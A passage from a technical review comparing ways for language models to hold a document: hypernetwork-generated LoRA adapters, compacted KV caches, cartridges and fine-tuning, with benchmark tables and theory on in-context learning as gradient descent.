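$$BA = \sum_{k} B^{(k)} A^{(k)}$$

These adapters don't have a fixed size, because their rank grows with the number of chunks. Chunking makes edits easy. If "Thursday" changes to "Friday", the hypernetwork redoes only the chunk that contains the word, while a KV cache needs recomputing from that word onwards. But the model also reads each chunk separately, so if a chunk boundary falls after "Thursday", the correction for "The meeting is on" contains nothing from the later text about the move.

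### Speed and accuracy

Charakorn and colleagues compared the hypernetwork with per-document distillation, which trains an adapter for each document by gradient steps. These are the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores are relative to the same model with the documents in context, cut to fit where necessary:

| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory |
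|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on the test question | 90% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

The last method needs the user's question in advance, so it only serves as an upper bound. The hypernetwork is much faster than distillation, but its lead in accuracy shrinks as distillation uses more questions. On a sample from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, going from 20 questions to 100 improved distillation from 51% to 65%, compared with 87% for Doc-to-LoRA. Charakorn and colleagues expect that hundreds or thousands of questions would put distillation ahead, and cartridges use tens of thousands of conversations.

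The 86% also overstates how much Doc-to-LoRA gets from the documents, because a model can answer many of these questions from general knowledge. In another team's test on the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B got 59% of its normal score without any documents. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached only 48% and 53%. With Mistral-7B as the base model, neither the hypernetwork nor distillation did much better on long documents than the model did with no document, and Charakorn and colleagues have no explanation for this.

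Doc-to-LoRA did much better on a needle test. It retrieved a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although its training texts had at most 256 tokens and Gemma's own window is 8K. This is only limited evidence of the exact recall that TTT-E2E lacked, because Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for this test, and it only ever had to store "the special magic number". It could learn to keep that number and discard everything else, which isn't possible when the questions aren't known in advance.

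### Detail disappears as the text grows

Doc-to-LoRA computes each layer's correction separately, while *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shares information between layers. It appends 148 memory tokens to the document, collects their vectors from every layer of Qwen3-8B, and passes them through a small transformer that mixes them across layers and tokens. The output is split and reshaped into the adapter of 21.8 million numbers from the first section, which has rank 8 and covers every attention and MLP matrix.

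SHINE first trains on 6 billion tokens to reproduce and complete texts from their adapters, and then trains to answer questions. On short web passages, it had an F1 score (word overlap with a reference answer) of 55.6, compared with 69.4 for the model with the passage in context and 23.2 without it. Fine-tuning an adapter on each passage scored 33.0 and took 29.3 seconds, while SHINE took 0.3 seconds.

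SHINE's score falls quickly as irrelevant text is added. On SQuAD, it scored 63.6 with the relevant passage alone, 53.4 when other passages brought the text to about 512 tokens, 44.5 at 1K and 37.5 at 2K. The model with the text in context stayed near 85 at every length, and without the text it scored 22.0. At 2K tokens, the adapter provided only about a quarter of the benefit of having the text in context. SHINE was trained on texts of at most 1,150 tokens, but most of the drop came before that length.

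Liu and colleagues also trained a version for long documents, on texts of up to 18K tokens. It processes a document's chunks in order, and the earlier chunks influence how it encodes the later ones. It recovered between 16% and 34% of the benefit of having the document in context on five sets of questions about long documents, and 85% on meeting summaries. They attribute the remaining gap to too little training, but the higher score on summaries also suggests that adapters keep the gist of a long text much better than its details.

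### Facts the model could not have guessed

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent, presents CLIK, a system that divides the adapter into small blocks. As CLIK generates the blocks, each one attends to the other blocks and to the full document, which isn't first compressed into a fixed number of vectors. When the blocks couldn't attend to each other, the average F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4.

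Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE were retrained with the same base model (Qwen3-4B), training data and adapter shape as CLIK to make the comparison fairer. On six sets of questions, CLIK averaged 30.0, SHINE 21.2 and Doc-to-LoRA 13.6, while the model with the text in context averaged 50.4. Doc-to-LoRA scored below the 16.8 that the model got with no text, mostly because it gave long answers when asked for only the answer. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the reference words, almost as many as CLIK's 82%.

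Tests with invented facts separate knowledge from answer style. In one of them, two copies of a passage differ in a single fact, as if one copy put the meeting on Monday and the other on Thursday. The model has to answer the same question correctly with each copy's adapter. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Text in context | CLIK | SHINE | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
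| Facts about invented people and places | 91.4 | 67.4 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Two copies that differ in one fact, both correct | 88.6 | 56.3 | 34.9 | 22.8 |
| A passage that contradicts a well-known fact | 84.7 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 37.9 |

Without the text or an adapter, the model scored between 0 and 1.3. This comparison is the best evidence that an adapter made in one pass can carry specific new facts. The method is still unreliable, though, since the best system missed a third of the invented facts when it had only one passage to store.

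The ranking of the three systems is less certain. CLIK's training took 39,100 GPU-hours, about three times as many as either rival's. Zhong and colleagues also enlarged SHINE and trained it for 23,700 GPU-hours. It averaged 25.3, slightly more than the 23.7 of a smaller CLIK trained with almost the same compute. They attribute CLIK's lead to its architecture, but its additional training compute probably explains much of it.

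### What an adapter saves

Zhong and colleagues also measured the resources needed to keep documents of 2,048 tokens ready for questions. They compared CLIK with an ordinary stored cache, with SnapKV, which keeps only the most relevant cache entries, and with LLMLingua-2, which deletes the less informative words from the text.

| Method | Stored per document | Preparation | Output tokens per second, 32 requests | Average F1 |
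|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full cache | 288 MiB | 182 ms | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| SnapKV, 256 tokens | 36 MiB | 183 ms | 9,000 | 39.4 |
| LLMLingua-2, a quarter of the text | under 0.01 MiB | 25 ms | 8,100 | 32.9 |
| CLIK | 40.5 MiB | 427 ms | 8,300 | 30.0 |

CLIK takes 245 milliseconds longer to prepare than the full cache but then generates text faster. It would make up that time after about 3,400 output tokens, or seven 500-token answers, while a cartridge would need thousands of such answers.

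Both shortening methods, SnapKV and LLMLingua-2, were more accurate than CLIK, and neither needed an adapter. SnapKV uses the question to select its entries, so it takes another 186 milliseconds for each new question. LLMLingua-2 adds 46 milliseconds per question, and CLIK adds only 3.5. CLIK therefore suits the small group of users who ask many questions about the same document, need the answers almost immediately and can accept more mistakes.

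An adapter is also awkward to extend. Zhong and colleagues gave the generator the previous adapter and only the newest part of a conversation, without training it to do this, and the score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. Producing a new adapter from the whole history worked better, but it requires the system to re-read that history at every turn.

An adapter can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to its document. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked Gemma the SQuAD questions. Gemma scored 0.096 out of 1 with the adapter and 0.201 with the sentence in its prompt instead. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters suited only to questions about the document, because its training included no others. The retrained systems in Zhong and colleagues' tests did less damage, and the model still correctly answered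 about 96% of the general-knowledge questions it had previously got right.

Much of each adapter seems to be a general adjustment that depends little on the document. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared SHINE's adapters for 500 passages and found an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they all change the weights in the same direction. They also warn that stacking adapters from many documents uses more memory with each one.

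### Reproducing documents with a 284-billion-weight model

Doc-to-LoRA needs a new hypernetwork for every base model. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) reduce this work by putting about 90% of the hypernetwork in a shared trunk, with thin entry and exit layers for each base model. They trained the trunk on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The largest base model in earlier work had 14 billion weights.

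In a trial with 64-token texts, V4-Flash predicted more than 90% of tokens correctly with the pretrained trunk, but less than 75% with a hypernetwork trained from scratch for the same number of steps. So what the trunk learned about turning text into weights for small models carries over to a large one. The transfer still takes a lot of compute, as the main run used 64 H200s for about three days, or some 4,600 GPU-hours.

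The Internalizer's training has one task. V4-Flash receives the adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document." and has to predict the text. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, its first choice was the correct token 84.9% of the time. Without the adapter, V4-Flash predicted 63.4% of the tokens in the same documents. The result depends strongly on length, as these figures for one set of long documents show:

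| Document length | With adapter | Without adapter |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 tokens | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| 1,024 tokens | 87.3% | 65.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| 8,192 tokens | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 16,384 tokens | 25.4% | 67.6% |

The network was trained on documents of up to 4,096 tokens. At twice that length, the adapter it wrote was nearly useless, and at four times that length it made the model's predictions much worse, even though the adapter's rank grew with the document's length.

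An accuracy of 84.9% is further from having the document than it sounds, because the test is teacher-forced. At every position the model receives the true text so far and predicts only the next token, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. If errors were spread evenly, a model writing the document by itself would make its first mistake after about six tokens on average. The accuracy also includes words that anyone could guess. The adapter removed about 59% of the errors that V4-Flash made without it, and the remaining ones probably include many names and numbers, which Devine and colleagues describe as the hardest tokens to store.

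Answering a question is also harder because the prompt may not contain the words that lead up to the answer in the document. After "The meeting moved from Monday to", the adapter only has to add "Thursday", but a question about when the meeting is doesn't include that phrase. Saka's experiments and the cartridge trained on the text of AMD's annual report both showed this gap between reciting a text and answering questions about it. SHINE's results suggest that training on reproduction is a useful first stage if training on questions follows. Devine and colleagues leave training on questions to future work, so it is unknown how much of a stored document V4-Flash can use.

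The memory savings are doubtful too. V4-Flash's cache is so compressed that 4,096 tokens take only about 14 megabytes. The adapter for a document of that length has rank 144 in three matrices per layer. If V4-Flash has about 40 layers and vectors as long as Qwen3-8B's, the adapter takes more than 140 megabytes. Devine and colleagues mainly want to use the adapter alongside the document to improve accuracy, but they have not tested this yet.

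### Rewriting an agent's adapter from feedback

Adapters may be better suited to changing how a model behaves than to storing what a document contains. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, uses them to help an agent learn from failed attempts. The hypernetwork first turns the agent's instructions and a few examples into an adapter. If the agent fails, a supervisor model reviews the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The hypernetwork then generates a replacement adapter from the instructions, the examples and the latest feedback. The agent gets up to ten attempts. It therefore keeps a short written record from one attempt to the next, and the adapter is only a way of applying that record.

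The most relevant comparison is with Reflexion, an older method that puts the same kind of feedback into the context. With Qwen3-4B as both agent and supervisor, vSFT completed 92.7% of the household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 78.8% for Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, vSFT completed 49.0% of the tasks and Reflexion 30.8%.

Part of this lead comes from training the hypernetwork on successful attempts from each benchmark. Fine-tuning the agent on ALFWorld before using Reflexion raised its score to 83.1%. With this fine-tuning, Reflexion nearly matched vSFT in familiar kinds of rooms (90.0% against 92.9%) but not in new ones (76.1% against 92.5%). In a separate comparison on tasks that both methods had failed at first, Wen and colleagues moved Reflexion's feedback from the context into the weights without changing the wording. The agent solved more of these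 tasks than it had with the feedback in the context, so the adapter does seem to make the model follow advice more reliably.

This ability needs its own training. Wen and colleagues started from Doc-to-LoRA's pretrained hypernetwork, which had a success rate near zero before they trained it further. The resulting adapters can also interfere with how the model reads its context. With an adapter made for ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's average on a set of long-context tasks fell from 44.3 to 38.6. Its score for looking up exact values in the context fell from 54.6 to 12.4, though it got much better at multiple-choice questions.

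## Whether learning from context generalises as well as fine-tuning

In Saka's experiment, Qwen3-4B could recite a new fact after repeated training on it, but answered rephrased questions about it much worse than when the fact was in its prompt. However, one line of theory suggests that learning from context and fine-tuning should generalise alike, because attention can itself carry out gradient descent.

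### Attention as a gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains two examples of an unstated rule that maps two numbers to one: $(1,0)\to 3$ and $(0,1)\to 1$. The model has to give the output for $(2,1)$. The rule "three times the first number plus the second" fits both examples and gives 7.

A gradient-descent learner can start with weights $w=(0,0)$, predict $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and take one step on the squared error over the examples. Starting from zero, the step gives

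$$w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs and $y_i$ the outputs. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, this is $3\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)=(3,1)$, and the prediction for $(2,1)$ is 7.

Linear attention gets the same answer without changing any weights. Let each example's input be its key, its output be its value, and the new input be the query. The scores are the dot products, 2 and 1, and the output is $2\times 3+1\times 1=7$. The two methods always agree because they compute the same sum in a different order:

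$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)=\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a general construction of this kind. They also trained single linear-attention layers on random regression problems, and the trained layers made almost exactly the predictions of one gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this is the best such a layer can do on these problems.

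One step often gives a poor fit, though. If the second example is instead $(1,1)\to 4$, which follows the same rule, the step gives $w=(7,4)$. Both methods then answer 18 instead of 7, because the two inputs overlap and a single step counts the shared part twice. A smaller learning rate could correct this answer but would leave the answers for other inputs wrong. Least-squares regression, which finds the weights that best fit all the examples, gives $(3,1)$ and answers 7.

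Deeper transformers learn to correct for the overlap. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer can carry out gradient steps or the updates for a form of least squares. They also trained a 16-layer transformer on regression problems. On noiseless data, its predictions agreed closely with those of least squares and much less with those of one gradient step. So even on simple regression, a single gradient step describes only the shallowest networks.

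### Why the equivalence breaks in real models

Those networks trained only on regression problems, while language models learn from ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) also point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The matrices in LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023, are far less sparse.

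One study gave the 7-billion-weight LLaMA a few demonstrations of a task, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens in each case. Switching from prompting to fine-tuning changed these predictions more than reordering the demonstrations in the prompt did.

Shen and colleagues also argue that order distinguishes in-context learning from gradient descent. The order of examples matters in a prompt, but not in a gradient step on a whole batch, which averages over them. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent but little else, because steps on one example at a time also depend on order. LLaMA's in-context answers did, however, vary more with order than its answers after fine-tuning with the other methods they tried.

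Later papers found an exact equivalence that does apply to real architectures, but it is useless for storing a document. Suppose that, at some token, the context changes the vector entering a weight matrix $W$ from $a$ to $a'$. The layer would give the same output without the context if the matrix changed instead:

$$W a' = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

*Learning without training* (2025) studies updates of this kind, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends them to complete models with Google's Gemma architecture. Every token needs its own update because the vector $a$ differs from token to token. Calculating each update requires $a'$, which comes from running the model with the context. The hardware never makes these updates, which are another way of describing what attention already does.

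*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) shows how the softmax creates this dependence on the token. Linear attention can replace the cache with one fixed matrix. With the softmax, a cached token with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ adds $e^{q\cdot k_i}\,v_i$ to the unnormalised output for a query $q$, and no fixed matrix reproduces that for every query. The cache therefore acts like a weight update whose step sizes depend on the question, whereas fine-tuning fixes them before the question is known.

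### Invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

Comparing how learning from context and fine-tuning generalise requires facts that cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented several sets of such facts. They gave these to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, either as fine-tuning data or all together in the prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer contexts and the documents repeated one another. The model's answer to each question was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

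One dataset came from Berglund and colleagues, who had used it to demonstrate the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on "A is B" usually can't produce A when given B. The dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. For some of them, the training data always put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

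Gemini answered almost every question correctly with the dataset in its prompt but almost none after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four names on offer would have scored 25%. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects both a failure to learn the reversal and a strong bias towards the wrong names, so it exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

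The gap was smaller on comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to recognise that glon are less dangerous than femp. Nonsense words seem to interfere with in-context learning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's score with the data in the prompt fell considerably.

Another set tested syllogisms. The model had to combine "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some conclusions follow simple patterns of word association, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

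The most realistic test used a taxonomy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The data consisted of 2,200 short articles in different styles. In-context learning was only moderately better than fine-tuning overall. On the hardest questions, about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, it was barely better.

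In-context learning also needs a sufficiently capable model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some parts of the taxonomy test, including the syllogisms. All these models are old, and newer ones use long prompts better, so the advantage of context may have grown. Saka's result with Qwen3-4B at least shows that newer models still have trouble applying facts learned by fine-tuning.

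### Why a gradient step learns one direction

A gradient step on a text $D$ changes the log-probability of another text $Q$ by approximately

$$\eta\; g_Q\cdot g_D$$

where $g_Q$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. $Q$ becomes more likely only if the weight changes that help $D$ also help $Q$. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example of two texts with orthogonal gradients, whose product is zero. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" makes the film more likely after the name. It doesn't tell the model which name to produce after the film.

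When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look up either half of it. Its main training presumably contained many texts that state a relation in one direction and later use it in the other, so the model has practised this with whatever is in its context.

Fine-tuning can sometimes work around the problem. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals in the taxonomy, although it had failed completely on the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help. If the data also includes the fact that eagles have wings, the model has another route from "eagles" to "birds". An isolated new fact, such as a changed meeting date, has no related facts to support it.

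A model can also have a fact in its weights but be unable to retrieve it. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a tiny transformer on artificial sentences in which filler words indicated what kind of fact would follow. It learned the facts but scored almost zero on prompts without filler, which are like asking it to continue "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". After some fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it could also answer about the other half, because the fine-tuning had taught it a way to retrieve facts it already had.

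Training can also prepare a model to learn from a gradient step. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, 2025) adjusted the starting weights of Llama 3.2 1B so that one step on a text would change its answers as if the text were in the prompt. This resembles TTT-E2E, but the outer loop trains on questions about the text instead of the text's next tokens. The model became much better at answering reversed questions, though these remained harder than questions in the original direction.

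The same paper tested passages from SQuAD, using the correct answers as the training target. One gradient step gave 47% accuracy with ordinary starting weights and 59% with the adjusted ones, compared with 88% when the passage was in the prompt. Restricting the step to a LoRA adapter raised accuracy to 72%. The passages are short, and the preparation used 82,000 questions of the same kind as the test. But these results suggest that the training target partly explains TTT-E2E's poor recall, and that gradient steps can produce better recall.

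### Training on inferences drawn in context

If the weights learn only what the training text makes explicit, adding what the text implies should help. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write additional training data. The model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately, and it also read the whole dataset and listed what followed from each document in combination with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data and these additions.

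This largely closed the gap. Compared with Gemini given the data in its prompt, the augmented model did about as well on the celebrities, better on the syllogisms, and often better on the taxonomy.

The instructions for rephrasing included examples of reversals, so many of the test's answers were probably already in the training data in some form. Fine-tuning stored the results of reasoning that took place in context, so the success doesn't mean that the model learned to reverse facts through fine-tuning.

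Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, got similar results with 75 hypothetical news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and the correct answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights answered the questions well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

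The best remedy tested was to have the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in its context, then fine-tune it on the questions and answers without the item. Self-study for cartridges works on the same principle. With the question-and-answer method, Qwen2.5-14B nearly matched its in-context accuracy in mathematics and coding but fell further short in the other three subjects. Training on paraphrases of the news helped little, so a model may need examples of how a fact is used rather than other wordings of it.

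When Park and colleagues put the news item in front of each question during training, the model learned almost nothing that it could use without the item. They call this contextual shadowing. The training signal for the right answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. In a hypothetical example, if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without the item and 0.99 with it, including the item makes the signal 75 times weaker.

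This is a problem for methods that take gradient steps on a document in its natural order. For example, a contract might define a term on page 1 and apply it on page 3. Training on the applications would teach the model how to use the definition, but if page 1 is still in the attention window, the model predicts them easily and learns little from them. This probably affects TTT-E2E, which takes its steps with an 8K window.

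*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) shows how to keep helpful text in the context without losing the training signal. Llama 3.2 3B had to translate strings through a chain of made-up languages, using a different phrasebook for each step. It first learned to use phrasebooks in its prompt. It then trained on one fixed set of phrasebooks, with the relevant entries in the prompt but some deleted at random. The model learned to translate without any phrasebook in the prompt, and needed about a tenth as many examples as when it trained without phrasebooks in the prompt. It memorised only the entries whose deletion had made its predictions worse, which fits the explanation of contextual shadowing.

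The extra computation undermines the idea of a fast update. Suppose a model writes ten tokens of inferences for every token of a document, then trains once on the document and the inferences together. For each document token, reading takes one forward pass, writing takes ten, and training on all eleven tokens takes the equivalent of 33, since a training pass is about three times as much work as a forward pass. The total is about 44 times the arithmetic of reading the document alone, before counting attention. At 100 tokens per second, writing the inferences for a 2,000-token document also takes more than three minutes, unless the server writes several at once.

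The method also requires anticipating the questions. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, most of which yield no useful inference. A model with the facts in context has to draw only the inference that the question requires. Hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA avoid the wait by training in advance on questions about millions of other documents, but their adapters have to support inferences that nobody has written out about a new document.

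### Patterns, skills and large numbers of examples

Fine-tuning looks better for learning a general pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages, whose grammars determine which strings of symbols are valid. The models received up to 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The test measured how reliably they gave new valid strings a higher probability than slightly altered, invalid ones.

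Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, though a few models came close when given example strings in the prompt. On strings from different languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one in the examples. In-context results also varied greatly between models and changed with the language's symbols, while fine-tuning worked about equally well across models and symbols.

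These models have between 0.5 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models did better in context, so fine-tuning's lead might shrink or disappear in current commercial models. The result still makes sense, because attention can't look up a grammar that no single string contains, while gradient descent is good at extracting regularities that recur across hundreds of examples.

Fine-tuning also improved with more examples in the other experiments. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to sort news articles by topic, its accuracy rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512. The model needed hundreds of fine-tuning examples to do about as well as it did with a few examples in the prompt.

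Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a skill, using an invented procedure that transforms mathematical expressions as differentiation does, but by different rules. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. More examples hardly improved the in-context results but kept improving the fine-tuned ones. With eight examples, fine-tuning also improved when a statement of the expression's type came before each training answer. Putting the statement after the answer didn't help, so the benefit probably came from the model writing out a reasoning step before it answered.

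Fine-tuning can improve a model at a task while weakening its in-context learning. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models for translation and then gave them a translated example very similar to the new sentence. Models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt used this example less well than the original models did. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen examples in the prompt weakened this ability further, because those examples were rarely useful and the models learned to ignore them. Fine-tuning with only similar examples made the models more likely to copy from the prompt blindly. Mixing random and similar examples preserved both in-context learning and the gains from fine-tuning.

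Park and colleagues similarly noticed that, as a model got better at answering from memory, it sometimes got worse at answering with the news item in its prompt, although longer training often reversed the decline. This side effect could be a problem for an assistant that stored some documents in its weights, because it would still have to read others in its prompt.

### Measuring the gain in bits

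Chlon and Huang provide a common measure for all these cases. They define the gain from a memory as the reduction in $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. The memory can be a cache or a set of fine-tuned weights. The expected gain has three parts:

$$\text{gain}=\text{bits stored}+\text{prior repair}-\text{decoding loss}$$

The bits stored are the information the memory $Z$ holds about the answer $Q$, measured by their mutual information $I(Q;Z)$. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers are like in general. It equals $D_{\text{KL}}(P_Q\,\|\,p_0)$, the divergence of the model's original predictions $p_0$ from the true frequencies of the answers $P_Q$. The decoding loss is how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction from the memory.

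Suppose a meeting is equally likely to be on any of four days. Without help, a model gives each day a probability of 1/8 and the other half to words that are not days. Its loss is 3 bits. Four different memories would have these effects:

| Memory | Probability of the right day | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only that the answer is one of the four days | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
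| The day, fully used | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The day, partly used | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The day, but out of reach for this question | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Saka's gradient steps, which taught the model a document's vocabulary but not its answers, are like the case in the first row. The reversal curse is like the case in the last row, since the weights contain the fact but the model can't retrieve it from the question.

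The formula is true by definition, because its derivation adds and subtracts the same logarithms, but it is useful for the limits it sets. A cache can't store anything that has fallen out of the context window. Fine-tuned weights can't store more bits than the trainable parameters contain, and full fine-tuning has to fit new data into the same parameters that hold the results of the main training. If all the data fits in the window, a transformer's cache loses none of it, so fine-tuning can do better only by making better use of the same information, and its advantage can't exceed the cache's decoding loss.

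They tested these limits on a transformer with only 104,194 weights, which had learned to solve regression problems from examples in its context. Its window held the last 8 or 16 examples. When all the examples fitted, the cache did better than fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. Once the window was full, further examples did not improve the cache's results, while fine-tuning's gain rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024. Fine-tuning overtook the 8-example window at 128 examples and the 16-example window at 256.

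In both cases, fine-tuning did better only once the data was 16 times the length of the window. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in a language model, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning isn't necessarily better just because the data overflows the window. Fine-tuning also needs enough data for the gradient steps to learn from, and all of it must bear on the same pattern. Every example in this test came from one regression rule, so later examples could make up for the loss of earlier ones, whereas a later clause in a contract can't make up for the loss of an earlier one.

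Chlon and Huang could also use the limits to predict which method would do better without running both. In 25 of 64 comparisons on this transformer, one method's measured gain exceeded the other's theoretical maximum, and the prediction was right every time. Such a prediction requires knowing exactly how much information the data holds about the answers. They could calculate this because they had designed the data, but nobody knows it for an ordinary document.

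They compared the two methods on real text using GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Four passages of Shakespeare fitted in its context window, but GPT-2 predicted new passages better after fine-tuning on the four than with them in the prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They attribute this to GPT-2 learning Shakespeare's style better through its weights than from its context. Newer models should adapt to a style in the prompt more fully, which would leave less for fine-tuning to add.

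## The same document in context, cache and weights: direct comparisons

People who give a model a document usually want facts from it, rather than a broad pattern like Shakespeare's style. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon, compared the main ways of storing such facts. The team used Qwen3-8B and the five question sets on which Hardalov and colleagues had tested cartridges.

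For each document, the researchers made a cartridge and a cache compacted by attention matching, as well as a rank-64 LoRA adapter, an MLP adapter (a small extra network in every layer) and a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. Every method that needs training used the same synthetic questions and distillation target.

### One document at a time

These are the scores when the model has the right document, with both kinds of cache at half their normal size:

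| Method | Average of five sets | IT support notes | Financial reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No document | 24.9 | 21.1 | 2.9 |
| Text in context | 73.6 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Attention matching | 73.4 | 76.0 | 66.4 |
| Cartridge | 70.6 | 75.8 | 62.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 64.5 | 74.3 | 49.0 |
| MLP adapter | 62.2 | 72.5 | 44.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 76.0 | 41.6 |

On average, the LoRA adapter provided 81% of the benefit of having the text in context, and the cartridge provided 94%. Where the document was stored made little difference for the IT support notes but a large difference for financial reports, which are full of figures.

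Full fine-tuning had the lowest average score, even though it can change every weight. It did worst on tests that require a strict answer format. Rakotonirina and colleagues link this to damage to the model's general abilities.

Attention matching's high score depends on light compression. At 20-fold compression, its score on financial reports fell from 66.4 to 19.3. At 100-fold compression, its score on patient records fell from 87.7 to 46.5, while the score for cartridges fell only from 81.1 to 77.3. Beyond 50-fold, attention matching scored about 10 points lower than adapters of the same size. Attention matching is therefore better for halving a cache, and cartridges are better for making one very small.

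The comparison between cartridges and LoRA is not entirely even, although both use the same data. The cartridge scores match those that Hardalov and colleagues reported for cartridges trained together with other documents' cartridges. At 20-fold compression, training them together raised accuracy on patient records from 73.6% to 79.0%, even when only the right cartridge was loaded. The LoRA adapters were trained alone and scored 75.3% on the same records, so much of the cartridges' lead there may come from the training method.

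The ranking also changed with the model. On Gemma-3-12B, cartridges averaged 37.3, well below LoRA's 50.8, while attention matching scored 65.2 and the text in context 68.9. On both models, though, LoRA adapters stored facts less reliably than the context did. Both models are mid-sized, and the tests cover facts but not skills such as coding.

### How much space an adapter takes

A fair comparison also has to consider storage. The rank-64 adapter changes the three MLP matrices in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, so it contains

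$$36 \times 3 \times 64 \times (4{,}096 + 12{,}288) = 113{,}246{,}208$$

numbers. The model caches 73,728 numbers per token, so the adapter takes exactly as much space as 1,536 tokens of cache, or 226 megabytes at two bytes per number. Each unit of rank corresponds to 24 tokens.

On the financial reports, which average 1,026 tokens, the adapter scored 14 points lower than the cartridge in the table, although it is three times as large as the cartridge and larger than the uncompressed cache of the whole report. On the patient records, which average 11,700 tokens, a cartridge at 100-fold compression (about 117 entries) scored two points higher than an adapter 13 times its size.

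Rakotonirina and colleagues matched the storage for each document, and cartridges beat LoRA and MLP adapters on all five sets. Making the adapters larger helped only up to a point, so lack of space can't explain their lower scores.

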